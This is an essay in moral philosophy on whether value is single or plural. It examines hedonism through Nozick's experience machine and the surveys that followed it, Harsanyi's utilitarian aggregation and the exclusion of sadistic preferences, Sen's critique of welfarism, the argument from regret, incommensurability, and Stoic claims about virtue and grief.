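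Our dislike of vice, like our dislike of broken promises, may persist after we have agreed to set the harm aside, and that weakens the evidence. But a hedonist who accepts Ross's stipulation has to say that nothing would be lost if everyone became cruel, as long as better weather made up for the lost pleasure. Hurka gives a smaller example, in which a torturer enjoys his victim's pain. Hedonism implies that this is better than if the torturer felt nothing, as long as the victim suffers equally either way. The hedonist can object that the enjoyment will lead him to torture more people, but not that it is bad in itself.

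These cases are about what is simply good, so they don't count against a philosopher who is a hedonist only about welfare. To refute that philosopher, we need a case about what is good for a person.

### Nozick's machine

Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), a passage from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, describes a thought experiment in which neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. In fact, you are floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You can choose your experiences in advance, with help from a library of other people's lives. Once inside, you won't know you are in a machine. Other people can plug in too, so you needn't stay out to look after them. The question is whether you should plug in for life.

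Nozick thought we would not plug into a machine that could give us any experience we wanted, and he gave three reasons. We want to do certain things as well as have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in the machine's tank isn't courageous, kind, or witty. The machine would also limit us to a reality that people have made.

The argument against hedonism is an inference to the best explanation. Adapting the version that Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out before criticising it, we can state it like this:

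1. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality to a life in the machine.
2. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of *that* is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
4. Hedonism implies that only how a life feels is good for the person living it, so hedonism is false.

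Philosophers long treated the argument as decisive. By one incomplete count, at least twenty-eight had written that it refuted hedonism or any theory that welfare depends only on a person's mental states. Few had checked the first premise or asked whether something else might explain it.

### What people choose

In 2010 the philosopher and psychologist Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine thought experiment. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine all along, and to say whether they wanted to leave it. He divided them into three groups. Only 13 per cent of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison chose to leave, compared with 50 per cent of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco and 54 per cent of those told nothing about their real lives.

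If most people cared greatly about reality for its own sake, more of them should have wanted to leave. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. When he told another group that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine.

The groups were very small. With 24 people, a result of 50 per cent is compatible with a true figure from about 30 to 70 per cent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives 13 per cent as the result for the reversed story as a whole, but that figure comes only from the prison version, in which leaving meant giving up a great deal of pleasure. De Brigard didn't test Nozick's original story on his students, so he couldn't directly compare their responses to the original and reversed stories.

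For *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers surveyed four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven stories. Of the 79 who read Nozick's, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality to the machine. But about a third of those 66 gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as a worry that the machine might break down.

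Weijers then tried to remove the distractions. In his final version, students advise a stranger called Boris. Boris has just discovered that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. He must choose one or the other permanently, and he won't remember choosing. Since he has lived in both, neither is the status quo. About 55 per cent of the students thought he should choose the machine.

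The two stories therefore differ by about 40 percentage points. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers divides the difference into steps by comparing the stories in between:

| Change to the story | Increase in the share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Removing irrelevant details from Nozick's version | 16 points |
| Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself | 12 points |
| Making the stranger's past half machine and half reality | 12 points |

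Only the last step isolates the preference for the status quo, which on these figures accounts for about 12 of the 84 percentage points of reluctance, or roughly one seventh. Confusing details and the difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for someone else together account for about twice as much. The remaining 45 per cent or so still chose reality for Boris. An earlier version of the experiment, with 217 students, also found a 12-point gap between the last two stories.

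These shares depend on the order in which Weijers made the changes, and the last step may not isolate a single factor, because Boris's history also reminds readers that the machine has been much more fun for him. Even so, "status quo bias" is a poor summary of why people refuse to plug in.

The fact that 55 per cent chose the machine for Boris also does not show that most people are hedonists, because the machine in that story offers far more pleasure than reality does. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that a person could value reality for its own sake and still think that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions*, argues more generally that people answering such questions are calculating trade-offs, not reporting what they think is valuable.

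Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in reality, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Of these, 73 (90 per cent) said that he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland's survey had no option for "it makes no difference", which is the answer a hedonist should give. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that people who thought it made no difference would have split about evenly between the two available answers, and that only one of the 73 said anything like this when explaining their choice. This answers most of the objection. What Weijers and Nicholls call the freebie problem is more serious. Even someone who is nearly sure that hedonism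 is true has a reason to choose reality in case it is false, if they lose nothing by doing so.

But that explanation works only when choosing reality means giving up no pleasure. In Weijers's story about Boris, it meant giving up a lot, and about 45 per cent chose reality anyway. Some of them were no doubt confused or distrusted the machine. Still, neither a preference for the status quo nor a bet with nothing to lose explains their choice, and the simplest explanation is that many people think contact with reality is worth giving up a lot of pleasure for.

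### Pills, friends and philosophers

Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the experience machine with a pill, and the share of people who accepted the pleasant experiences rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The pill changes how people feel without giving them false experiences of the world, so someone can take it and still have a real job and real friends. It therefore tests whether people want their feelings to suit their situation, and the higher acceptance rate does not show that people dislike tanks and electrodes more than they value reality.

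Basil Smith, another critic of De Brigard, suggested in 2011 that people who stay in the machine may have a good reason, since leaving would mean losing the friends and places they know. Wanting to keep one's friends isn't obviously a bias. In a more varied sample drawn from two countries, Smith found that 71 per cent would stay when leaving meant starting again.

Weijers followed this up with two stories in his 2019 talk. In the first, 140 Americans recruited online considered a machine that would give them more enjoyable lives, including encounters with improved copies of the people they loved. Asked what was best for themselves, 42 per cent said they should accept. In the second, read by 101 people, the reader's friends and relatives had all entered machines of their own and couldn't be reached. This time, 68 per cent said they should accept. Weijers concludes that real life loses much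 of its appeal without one's existing relationships, and that reality matters less to people than Nozick thought.

The result supports hedonism less than it appears to. In the first story, most people refused the machine even though it offered the *experience* of friendship and more pleasure, so many of them seem to have cared whether their friends were really there. The second story also makes life outside the machine lonelier, so some of the increase may reflect the pleasure people expected to lose by staying out.

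In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) restates the case for status quo bias and adds risk aversion as another explanation. He also draws on Second Life, a virtual world where users say they have found meaning and fulfilment. But users usually know it is virtual, and most of the people they meet there are real, so their satisfaction is weak evidence about a solitary life of illusion.

In 2018, Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers follow the rules of a thought experiment better than people without philosophical training. He gave both groups several versions of the experience machine. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent from one version to the next. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others gave reasons that missed the point or broke the rules, such as one philosopher's answer that his girlfriend would be sad.

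In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked academic philosophers for their views on a hundred questions. About 77 per cent said they wouldn't enter the experience machine, and about 13 per cent said they would. On well-being, about 53 per cent accepted or leaned towards an objective list theory, which holds that several things are good for people whether or not they want them. About 19 per cent favoured desire satisfaction, and about 13 per cent favoured hedonism or another view based on experience.

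The survey shows how unpopular hedonism is among philosophers, but it adds little to the argument against it. Respondents were asked whether they would enter the experience machine, and a hedonist might refuse because she has children. Many had also learned from textbooks that refusing was the right answer.

### The hedonist replies

Hedonists can accept the figures and explain in terms of pleasure why people care about reality for its own sake. Silverstein (2000) argues in *In Defense of Happiness* that pleasure shapes our desires, so we come to want the things that have tended to make us happy. Knowing the facts and having real friends usually make us happy, so we come to want them for themselves. The desire then persists even when we imagine a machine that would make us just as happy without them.

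The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein's argument depends on psychological hedonism, the view that people are ultimately moved only by pleasure, and that refusing the experience machine is a counterexample to that view. But Silverstein's claim is about where desires come from, and a desire that began with pleasure can later lead someone to give up pleasure, as Mill's miser shows.

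The problem is the next step, from how a desire began to whether its object is valuable. A man might first come to love his wife because she makes him laugh, but it doesn't follow that laughter is all he loves in her, or all that is good about the marriage. The step works only if we assume that the process that produced the desire was unlikely to pick out anything valuable except pleasure, which is the point in dispute. Silverstein does show, however, that we would probably care about reality as we do even if it had no value in itself. This weakens the inference from caring to value, so opponents of hedonism need some other reason to think that we are right to care.

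Sharon Hewitt Rawlette attacks the evidence in a different way. In a 2009 article, written as Sharon Hewitt, she argued that our reactions to the machine are judgements made before reflection. We can't see where they come from, and thinking harder may not reveal it, so we can't treat them as direct evidence of what is good in itself. This is a fair warning, especially given how many people misread the story, but it applies equally to the judgement that only pleasure matters. Sidgwick reached that judgement in his "cool hour" without being able to see all of its causes.

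Hewitt Rawlette can reply that pleasure is a special case. In her later work, she holds that we are directly aware of pleasure's goodness when we feel it, and that we know the value of nothing else in this way. If she is right, we have an excellent reason to believe that pleasure is good. To show that it is the only good, she would also need to show that nothing can be good unless we can feel its goodness, and an opponent has no reason to grant that.

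Roger Crisp, a contemporary hedonist, poses an especially demanding version of the problem for his own view. He asks us to compare two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside. In one, a person writes a great novel, makes important discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. In the other, she only seems to, because she is in a machine. Nobody has to plug in or unplug, so the comparison doesn't depend on a preference for the status quo or worries about the machine breaking down. Hedonism implies that the lives are equally good for her, but most people think the real one is better.

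Crisp accepts the implication and asks why we resist it. He suggests that valuing accomplishment for its own sake has been useful to people, partly for evolutionary reasons and partly because those who aim at something other than pleasure often enjoy themselves more. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest instead that we are making a moral judgement without noticing. We admire the real novelist's life more because she gives something to the world and the woman in the machine doesn't, and we mistake our admiration for a judgement about welfare.

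We can test their explanation by comparing two lives that make the same contribution. Shelly Kagan described a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loved him and his colleagues respected him. In one version he was right, and in the other they were all deceiving him for their own gain. He might have done as much for the world in both versions, and he was no less virtuous in the second. Most people still think that the deceived man's life went worse *for him*. The moral explanation doesn't seem to cover this case, although Crisp's might, since caring whether people are deceiving us has certainly been useful.

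All these hedonists can also make Toby Ord's point that what we want doesn't settle what is good for us. He is right, so we can't deduce that reality is valuable from how many people prefer it. But the point is a problem for hedonists who rely on Mill's proof, which treated what people desire as the only evidence of what is desirable. A hedonist who gives up that evidence has to rely on reflective judgement, as Sidgwick did, and then the judgement that the deceived businessman was unlucky also counts as evidence.

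## Preference satisfaction and the single scale

Philosophers who reject hedonism because people want more than pleasure can adopt a preference account, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. Hurka calls this more democratic than hedonism. Freud refused painkillers at the end of his life so that he could think clearly. A hedonist has to say that he chose badly if the drugs would have given him a better balance of pleasure over pain. On a preference account, clear thinking was better for Freud because he preferred it.

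A preference-satisfaction account seems to leave no human value out, because it can count whatever people value as something they prefer. Kagan's deceived businessman wanted his family to love him, so on this account their pretence was bad for him even though he never found out. The woman at her friend's bedside wanted to keep her word. The account can include love and honesty without having to show that they are really amounts of pleasure.

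Most preference theorists hold that what a person prefers is good because she prefers it. If the good were instead the satisfaction of preferences, people could improve their lives by forming an intense desire that two and two make four. The majority view is still monist, because it gives the same explanation of why each thing is good.

But if a value counts only through people's preferences, its weight depends on how strong those preferences are. Suppose the hospice has one room facing the sea, and the manager has promised it to the dying man. Another patient wants it too. On this view, if the dying man is easy-going and would hardly mind losing the room, the promise gives the manager little reason to keep the room for him, apart from any effect on other people's trust. If he is quick to take offence, she has much more reason. Most people would think he has the same claim either way, because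 she made him the same promise.

### Harsanyi's sum

To judge what is good for a society, a preference theorist has to combine many people's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that the only reasonable way is to add them up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain his argument with two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. On each person's scale, a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. If Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut, an apple has a utility of 0.6 for her. Suppose a strawberry, measured the same way, has a utility of 0.5 for Bob.

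Harsanyi assumed that each person's ranking of such gambles obeys the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and that the moral ranking does too. He also needed a principle that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Ex-Ante Pareto. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. The argument then runs:

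1. On the moral scale, two bananas score 1 and two coconuts score 0. We want the score for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.
2. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut.
3. Ann has the same chance of an apple in both tosses, and Bob has the same chance of a strawberry. By Ex-Ante Pareto, the tosses are equally good.
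4. So the score for the apple and strawberry together equals the score for Ann's apple alone plus the score for Bob's strawberry alone.
5. Each of those scores is the person's own utility multiplied by a weight. If the weights are both 0.5, the total is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55.

With more people, the social value of an outcome is still a weighted sum of individual utilities: *W* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ.

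This is an impressive result to get from assumptions that don't involve adding, but the third step already leaves out some human values. Ann and Bob both do well or both do badly in the first toss, while one of them is certain to do worse than the other in the second. Someone who cares about equality might prefer the first toss for that reason, but Ex-Ante Pareto doesn't allow that preference. Harsanyi also meant the principle to exclude what he called "impersonal cultural values", so a wilderness that matters to nobody can't add anything to the sum.

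Critics have also questioned what the numbers measure. Ann's 0.6 comes from her attitude to a gamble, and a further argument is needed to show that it measures how much good an apple does her. John Broome, who did much to make Harsanyi's work known, calls this the standard objection.

### Ten thousand spectators

The sum has no way of distinguishing a decent preference from a cruel one. Suppose a television company can broadcast the torture of one man. He would lose 1,000 units of utility. Ten thousand viewers would mildly enjoy it, and each would gain 0.2 units, so each viewer's preference is five thousand times weaker than the victim's. With equal weights, the change in social value is:

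10,000 × 0.2 − 1,000 = +1,000

Any audience of more than 5,000 would make the broadcast an improvement. Other people's moral objections can enter the sum, but only as further preferences. If 4,000 people are appalled, and each prefers at a strength of 0.2 that the broadcast not happen, they subtract 800 units and leave a gain of 200. Another 1,001 such objectors would turn the gain into a loss. The sum includes the strength of each objector's preference, but leaves out their beliefs that the broadcast would be wrong even if nobody else objected and that the viewers' enjoyment is no argument for it.

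A utilitarian can say that real broadcasts like this would make viewers crueller and frighten everyone else. That is probably true, but on this argument the broadcast is wrong only because of its side effects, and would be acceptable if the company could prevent them.

Harsanyi did not accept such results. In "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", reprinted in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility. He admitted that people can have such preferences, but denied that these preferences give anyone a reason to satisfy them. Without the viewers' 2,000 units, the broadcast is a loss of 1,000 even before counting anyone's objections.

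He surely reached the right answer about the broadcast. But preference accounts are attractive partly because they let people decide for themselves what is good, so he needed a standard for rejecting some of those decisions.

### What could justify the exclusion

Cruel preferences may rest on mistakes. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, argued that ethics should use informed preferences, the ones a person would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. If Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B, but medicine A is the one that would cure him, his informed preference is for A. Correcting his preference doesn't impose anyone else's values on him, because he already wants to get better. Many other preferences can be corrected in the same way.

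Requiring full information doesn't correct the viewers' preferences, because they know exactly what they are watching. Harsanyi himself held that fully informed people could still differ in their preferences, because their drives and experiences give them different attitudes. So a person could be well informed and still be a sadist.

Harsanyi also set aside preferences that aren't really a person's own, such as those of people who wash their hands compulsively or pretend to sophisticated tastes. He counted among these a famous case from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which a man is intelligent enough to earn a living by solving difficult mathematical problems but takes pleasure only in counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls said we should first look for another explanation, such as a neurosis. If there isn't one, and the man would choose this life with full information,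 Rawls held that counting grass is central to his good.

Harsanyi thought that the more pointless a preference seems, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance. This is a sensible rule for diagnosis. But if doctors examined the man and found no compulsion, self-deception or unhappiness, Harsanyi would have to agree with Rawls. If he still insisted that the man was ill *because* the counting was pointless, he would be relying on a view about which activities are worth doing. James Griffin, who defended an informed-desire account, saw this danger. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a theorist who restricts which desires count has to say what the restriction is based on, and the answer may be a second value. In any case, mild pleasure in someone else's humiliation is too common to dismiss as a disorder.

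Harsanyi was unusually firm in rejecting standards of value independent of people's desires. He imagined Peter, a gifted young man who could become a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. An observer may say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or job prospects. But Harsanyi thought the observer couldn't say that mathematics was simply the more valuable career if Peter has no wish to choose on that basis, and he found it hard even to imagine an argument for such a claim. As evidence that value depends on desire, he argued that friendship would have no value in itself for solitary creatures who couldn't enjoy company. That is plausible, but it shows at most that friendship is good only for creatures who can want it, not that how good it is for them depends only on how much they want it.

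Another of Harsanyi's rules would exclude every "external" preference, which is roughly a preference about other people's lives and not one's own. There is a good reason for this rule even when no one is cruel. If a child has ten devoted relatives who all want her to be happy, and we count their wishes along with hers, her happiness gets more weight than an orphan's. But the rule excludes the relatives' loving preferences along with malicious ones, and it may not exclude the viewers' preferences, because they could say that they only want an enjoyable evening for themselves.

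Harsanyi gave the best answer in the reprinted essay. He argued that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. If we count people's preferences because we wish them well, it isn't arbitrary to exclude a wish for someone to suffer. But if goodwill is why preferences matter, someone who wishes a friend well may care about more than his preferences. She might also want him to have real friends and to know the truth.

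He could instead appeal to moral norms, which he allowed as a standard for judging preferences that affect other people. But he was a rule utilitarian and took the right norms to be those that would produce the most social utility. We can't use those norms to decide whether the viewers' enjoyment belongs in social utility, because we have to decide that before we can identify the norms.

The exclusion also creates a problem for the argument from the coin tosses. Suppose an earthquake has injured a stranger, and a malicious man would be delighted to hear about it. If he hears, he gets something he wants and nobody is worse off. By Ex-Ante Pareto, it is better that he hears, but if malicious preferences don't count, it is no better. Harsanyi can avoid the contradiction by applying the principle only to preferences he hasn't excluded. But he then has to make a moral judgement about which preferences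 count before he can apply the mathematics, so the mathematics can't support that judgement.

### Sen on commitment and rights

Amartya Sen doubted that one preference ranking could describe both what a person chooses and how well her life goes. In "Rational Fools" (1977), he distinguished sympathy from commitment. If the thought of a stranger being tortured makes you feel sick and you try to stop it, you are acting from sympathy, and you will feel better if you succeed. If the thought doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose what they expect to be worse for themselves.

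Suppose a woman cancels a week by the sea to keep a promise. If her preference is whatever she chooses, she got what she preferred, and a preference account of welfare implies that the week went well for her, even though she would say it was miserable. If her preference is instead whatever would have been best for her own life, she preferred the holiday, and the account leaves out the value she placed on keeping her promise. It is hard to see how the word "preference" can both cover everything she values and measure her welfare.

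Harsanyi recognised part of this problem. As Heath (1988) explains, he distinguished people's personal preferences from their moral preferences, which are those they have when they consider everyone's interests impartially, and he based judgements about social welfare on the moral ones. A person's moral preferences can go against her own interests, but a promise to one friend isn't an impartial concern for everybody. Hodgson (2014), in *Preferences versus evolution and morality*, raises a related difficulty in economics. He criticises an attempt by Herbert Gintis and Dirk Helbing to extend rational choice theory to moral values, because he sees a tension between using preferences as a general way to describe behaviour and trying to explain it.

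Sen's other main criticism was of welfarism, the view that we can judge how good a state of affairs is from people's utilities alone. He described two people, one hungry and one with plenty to eat. The state could make the well-fed person give up some food. Or it could leave the food where it is and allow the hungry person, who is a sadist, to torture the other. We can give the two options the same utilities:

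| | Hungry person | Well-fed person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Sharing the food | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Allowing the torture | 7 | 8 | 15 |

A welfarist has to treat the sharing and the torture as equally good. Changing the formula to give extra weight to the worse off, or to equality, won't help, because both rows contain the same pair of numbers. The rows differ because one person has a right not to be tortured, but utilities don't include information about rights or about what people deserve. If we learned that the well-fed person had stolen the food, sharing it might seem much better than before, but none of the numbers would change.

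Harsanyi's exclusion would rule out counting the sadist's gain, but not the gain of a hungry person who, without malice, gets the same three units by forcing the other to work for him. A welfarist can reply that societies with firm rights are happier in the long run. That gives us a reason to have rights, but it makes them valuable only for their effects on utility, and many people think the forced labourer has a complaint even in the rare case when forcing him to work has good effects.

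Sen also proposed a "vector view" of utility, which describes a person's utility with a list of numbers instead of one, because pleasures and desires can differ in kind as well as in amount. He read Mill's higher pleasures this way. Suppose one life scores 6 for enjoyment and 2 for achievement, another scores 4 and 5, and a third scores 7 and 5. The third is better than either of the others, whatever weights we use. To compare the first two, we need weights. If enjoyment and achievement count equally, the second life scores higher, by 9 to 8, but if enjoyment counts double, the first scores higher, by 14 to 13.

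A preference theorist who accepts the vector view could put malicious desires in a separate column and give it zero weight. This would be more candid than calling those desires ill-informed, and it would make clear that the weight doesn't come from how strongly people hold them.

### Regret after the right choice

Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker used regret to argue that there must be several values. People often regret what they had to give up even when they are sure they chose correctly. If a man chooses £10 over £5, it would be odd for him to mourn the £5. But a woman who rightly spends the afternoon with a friend may regret the book she could have finished. Johnson (1996) gives a clear statement of Stocker's argument, which we can set out like this:

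1. It can be rational to regret a lesser good after choosing a greater one.
2. This is rational only if the lesser good had something that the greater one lacks.
3. If both are just amounts of the same value, the greater good lacks nothing that the lesser one had.
4. So there is more than one value.

In "Monism, Pluralism, and Rational Regret", Hurka rejected the third premise. Hooker (1996) explains the distinction Hurka relied on. If you can give someone either one pleasure or that pleasure and another as well, the larger option includes the smaller, so choosing it leaves nothing to regret. But in Hurka's example, the ten and five units of pleasure go to different people, so the smaller pleasure is a separate instance of the same kind of good rather than part of the larger. Hurka (1996) says the same about pleasures at different times, and about pleasures that feel different, such as eating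 bagels and discussing philosophy. He thinks we should care about each good in proportion to its value, so it is fitting to be mainly pleased about the ten units and a little sorry about losing the five.

Hurka thinks there are several basic goods, but he argues that regret doesn't prove it. Hooker found this argument conclusive, while three other commentators did not.

McIntyre (1996) asks what a monist can regret missing. Suppose a reader chooses a novel by Edith Wharton over her short stories, rightly expecting more pleasure from it. She may still regret missing the satisfaction of finishing a story in one sitting. A monist can say that this pleasure would have felt different, but McIntyre thinks that regretting its loss makes sense only if the reader values the difference. Hurka answers that the lost option can be better in one respect even when it is worse overall, and that pluralists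 say the same when they regret losing some knowledge. His answer works well when the choice is between pleasures for two different people, since the smaller pleasure would have been better for the person who missed out. It is less convincing for the short stories, because a reader who values only pleasure has no reason to care which kind she missed.

Johnson asks why, if it is rational only to produce the most pleasure, it should matter that *this* person went without. The reason may be that he deserved the pleasure or was a friend, but then desert or friendship is a second value. Stocker (1996) compares seeing a film at one cinema with having exactly the same pleasure at another a few streets away. The difference in location gives nobody reason to regret missing the other cinema. A difference in person does matter, he says, because each person matters separately. He concludes that a theory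 that allows for this is already pluralist.

If each person's pleasure were a separate basic value, we would have at least as many basic values as people. Johnson notices a similar problem with the original argument. Someone can regret not writing one paper even though she wrote a better one, and it would be strange to conclude that each paper has its own kind of value. Hurka offers a more sensible test, on which a theory is monist if it gives the same explanation of why every good thing is good. "It is a pleasure" can explain why each person's pleasure is good.

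So the argument from regret fails as a general proof of pluralism. We can be sorry about the loss of anything we had reason to want, and a monist can have a reason to want each of two things. A narrower point remains, closer to one that Williams made about obligations. Suppose the woman had also promised to be at her sister's wedding that week. She was right to stay with her friend, but she still owes her sister an explanation, and perhaps some way of making it up to her. This seems true even if the sister had a wonderful day and hardly noticed. A hedonist would then have no lost pleasure to regret, and no preference would have been frustrated either. But this case depends on the view that promises matter apart from their results. Someone who doubted Ross's examples of that would doubt this one too, so regret adds little independent evidence.

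### Values without a common unit

If there are several basic values, people need some way to choose between them. Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability. Values are *incommensurable* if there is no common unit for comparing them precisely. Options are *incomparable* if no comparison between them holds, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good or related in any other such way. Someone who thinks two values can't be compared unless both are amounts of some third thing is confusing the two claims.

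Peter's choice between mathematics and history shows the difference. Suppose he is offered a post in each at £40,000 a year and can't say that either would be better. If they were exactly equal, another £500 a year for the history post would make it better. He may reasonably still be unable to say which is better, which suggests that the two careers don't have exact positions on one scale. Or they might have exact positions that he is unsure of, since he can't know how either career would go. Even without a common unit, he can compare some options. A history post that left him no time for research would clearly be worse than the post in mathematics.

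Griffin described a different problem for simple addition, which philosophers call a discontinuity. He thought that an informed person might rank a full human life above *any* number of years of dim contentment. But if the life is worth 1,000 units and each of those years is worth 1, then by addition 1,001 of those years would be better than the life.

A monist can get this result by letting each extra year add less than the one before. If the first is worth 1, the next ½, the next ¼ and so on, the total never reaches 2, however long the contentment lasts. Griffin answered that the person may think the later years keep their full value and still never add up to enough. It is hard to know how far to trust such a judgement, since nobody can imagine a thousand years of anything. Absolute priority also leads to strange conclusions about risk. If no amount of ordinary pleasure could make up for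 losing one's friendships, it would never be worth driving to the beach for fun, because there is always a tiny chance of a fatal crash. Absolute priority would also break one of the axioms behind Harsanyi's sum.

Chang argues that adding more of one good may not make a life better, even when it takes nothing away from the others. Suppose a life scores 5 each for knowledge, achievement and pleasure, for a total of 15. Raising pleasure to 20 brings the total to 30, but the life may now seem unbalanced and no better than before. Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz reply that balance must then be a dimension of value too. If we subtract the gap between the highest and lowest scores from each total, both lives come to 15. This saves the idea that a life is better if it is better in one way and no worse in any other, but it doesn't help a monist, because it adds another value to the list.

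People can still make reasoned choices without a single scale. Williams thought it baseless to assume that we can weigh two considerations only if they have something in common, since people weigh beauty against cost without treating either as a form of the other. Stocker gives the example of choosing between lying on a beach and discussing philosophy. We can ask which would make for a better day, and often the answer is easy.

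The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that "a better day", or what Griffin called "worth to one's life", will be a single basic value under another name. Harsanyi's method suggests why it needn't be. Ann's 0.6 for an apple records how she ranks apples against chances of bananas and coconuts, and doesn't mean that the three fruits contain different amounts of one ingredient that makes them good. Similarly, a person could rank friendship, knowledge and pleasure well enough for us to put numbers on them, and still value each for a separate reason.

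Sometimes a person may have no ranking to record. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that reasons often make several options eligible without singling one out, and that we then simply choose, as we take one tin of soup from a row of identical tins. This is easy to accept about a choice between a banana and a pear, but harder when a doctor has one bed for two patients and the one she turns away will ask her why.

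## Virtue and impartiality against personal attachment

Hedonists and preference theorists usually try to accommodate love and loyalty. Other philosophers have openly denied that these attachments give people the reasons they seem to. The ancient Stoics denied that losing someone you love is bad, and the English philosopher William Godwin denied that a man has more reason to rescue his mother than a more useful stranger. The Stoics and Godwin knew that most people would disagree.

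### The Stoic argument

The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, held that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil. They called everything else "indifferent", including health, wealth, sight and even life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Ethics* adds that they thought virtue was enough for happiness, so a happy life did not depend on luck at all. In a passage reprinted in *Two Scales of Value in Stoicism* (2025), the historian of philosophy David Sedley traces the doctrine to Socrates. In Plato's *Euthydemus*, Socrates argues that health and wealth benefit only people who know how to use them. The Stoic version runs roughly like this:

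1. Something good always benefits the person who has it, just as something hot always warms.
2. Health and wealth sometimes harm the person who has them. A cruel man who gets his strength back may use it to become crueller.
3. So health and wealth are not good.
4. Virtue includes knowing how to use everything else, so it never harms the person who has it.
5. People can misuse all the other things they call good, so virtue is the only good.

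The first premise is the weak one. A medicine can be good for one patient and bad for another, and health might likewise be good in most lives but not all.

Immanuel Kant began the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) with a similar observation. He wrote that courage, intelligence, wealth and health can all do harm in a bad person, and that only a good will is good without qualification. He considered a good will the highest good and the condition of all the others, but not the only good. On his view, a decent person's health and happiness are also good. A philosopher can therefore accept the Stoics' second premise without accepting their conclusion.

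### Grief as a mistake

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), the Stoics thought that emotions such as fear, envy and passionate love either are false judgements or arise from them, and that a perfectly wise person would not have them. For grief, the argument is short:

1. To grieve for a friend is to judge that something bad has happened.
2. Only vice is bad.
3. A friend's death is not vice.
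4. So the judgement is false, and a wise person would not make it.

The first premise is plausible, since it would be odd to grieve over something one didn't think was bad. The argument depends mostly on the second. The Stoics allowed the wise some good feelings, such as joy and caution, but they recognised no wise form of distress.

In *The Handbook*, Epictetus, a former slave who taught philosophy in the early second century, recommends an exercise for avoiding distress, starting with trifles. Someone with a favourite cup (or jug, in some translations) should remind himself that it is only a cup, so that he can bear it if it breaks. When he embraces his wife or child, he should remind himself that he is embracing a mortal, so that he can bear it if one of them dies.

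Epictetus lets the parent go on embracing the child, and people who remember that their families are mortal may well treat them better. But the reminder about the cup works because another cup will do just as well. The reminder about the child may lessen the shock of her death, but it gives no reason to think her death isn't bad. The woman in the earlier example knew her friend was dying when she cancelled her week by the sea, and she still went home sad. If she was mistaken, her mistake was to think his death was bad, and only the argument that virtue is the sole good could show that it wasn't.

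### Choosing what is not good

A Stoic whose child fell ill would still send for a doctor, because the Stoics classed health as a "preferred indifferent". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists education and wealth. Robertson, in *Notes on Stoic Ethics in Cicero’s De Finibus*, explains that the Stoics called a thing "valuable" rather than "good" if it accorded with nature or brought about something that did. He calls this selective value. The lives and health of loved ones also belong in this class, although the Stoics counted friendship between virtuous people as a real good.

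Ancient critics of the Stoics asked how anyone could have a reason to select things that make no difference to how well a life goes. For the Stoics, acting virtuously consists largely in selecting natural things well, as a father does when he tries to get medicine for his daughter. But if her recovery would not make her life or his any better, it is hard to say why aiming at it is wiser than aiming at something else. Plutarch accused the Stoics of arguing in a circle, since they explained the good as sensible selection and sensible selection by its connection with the good.

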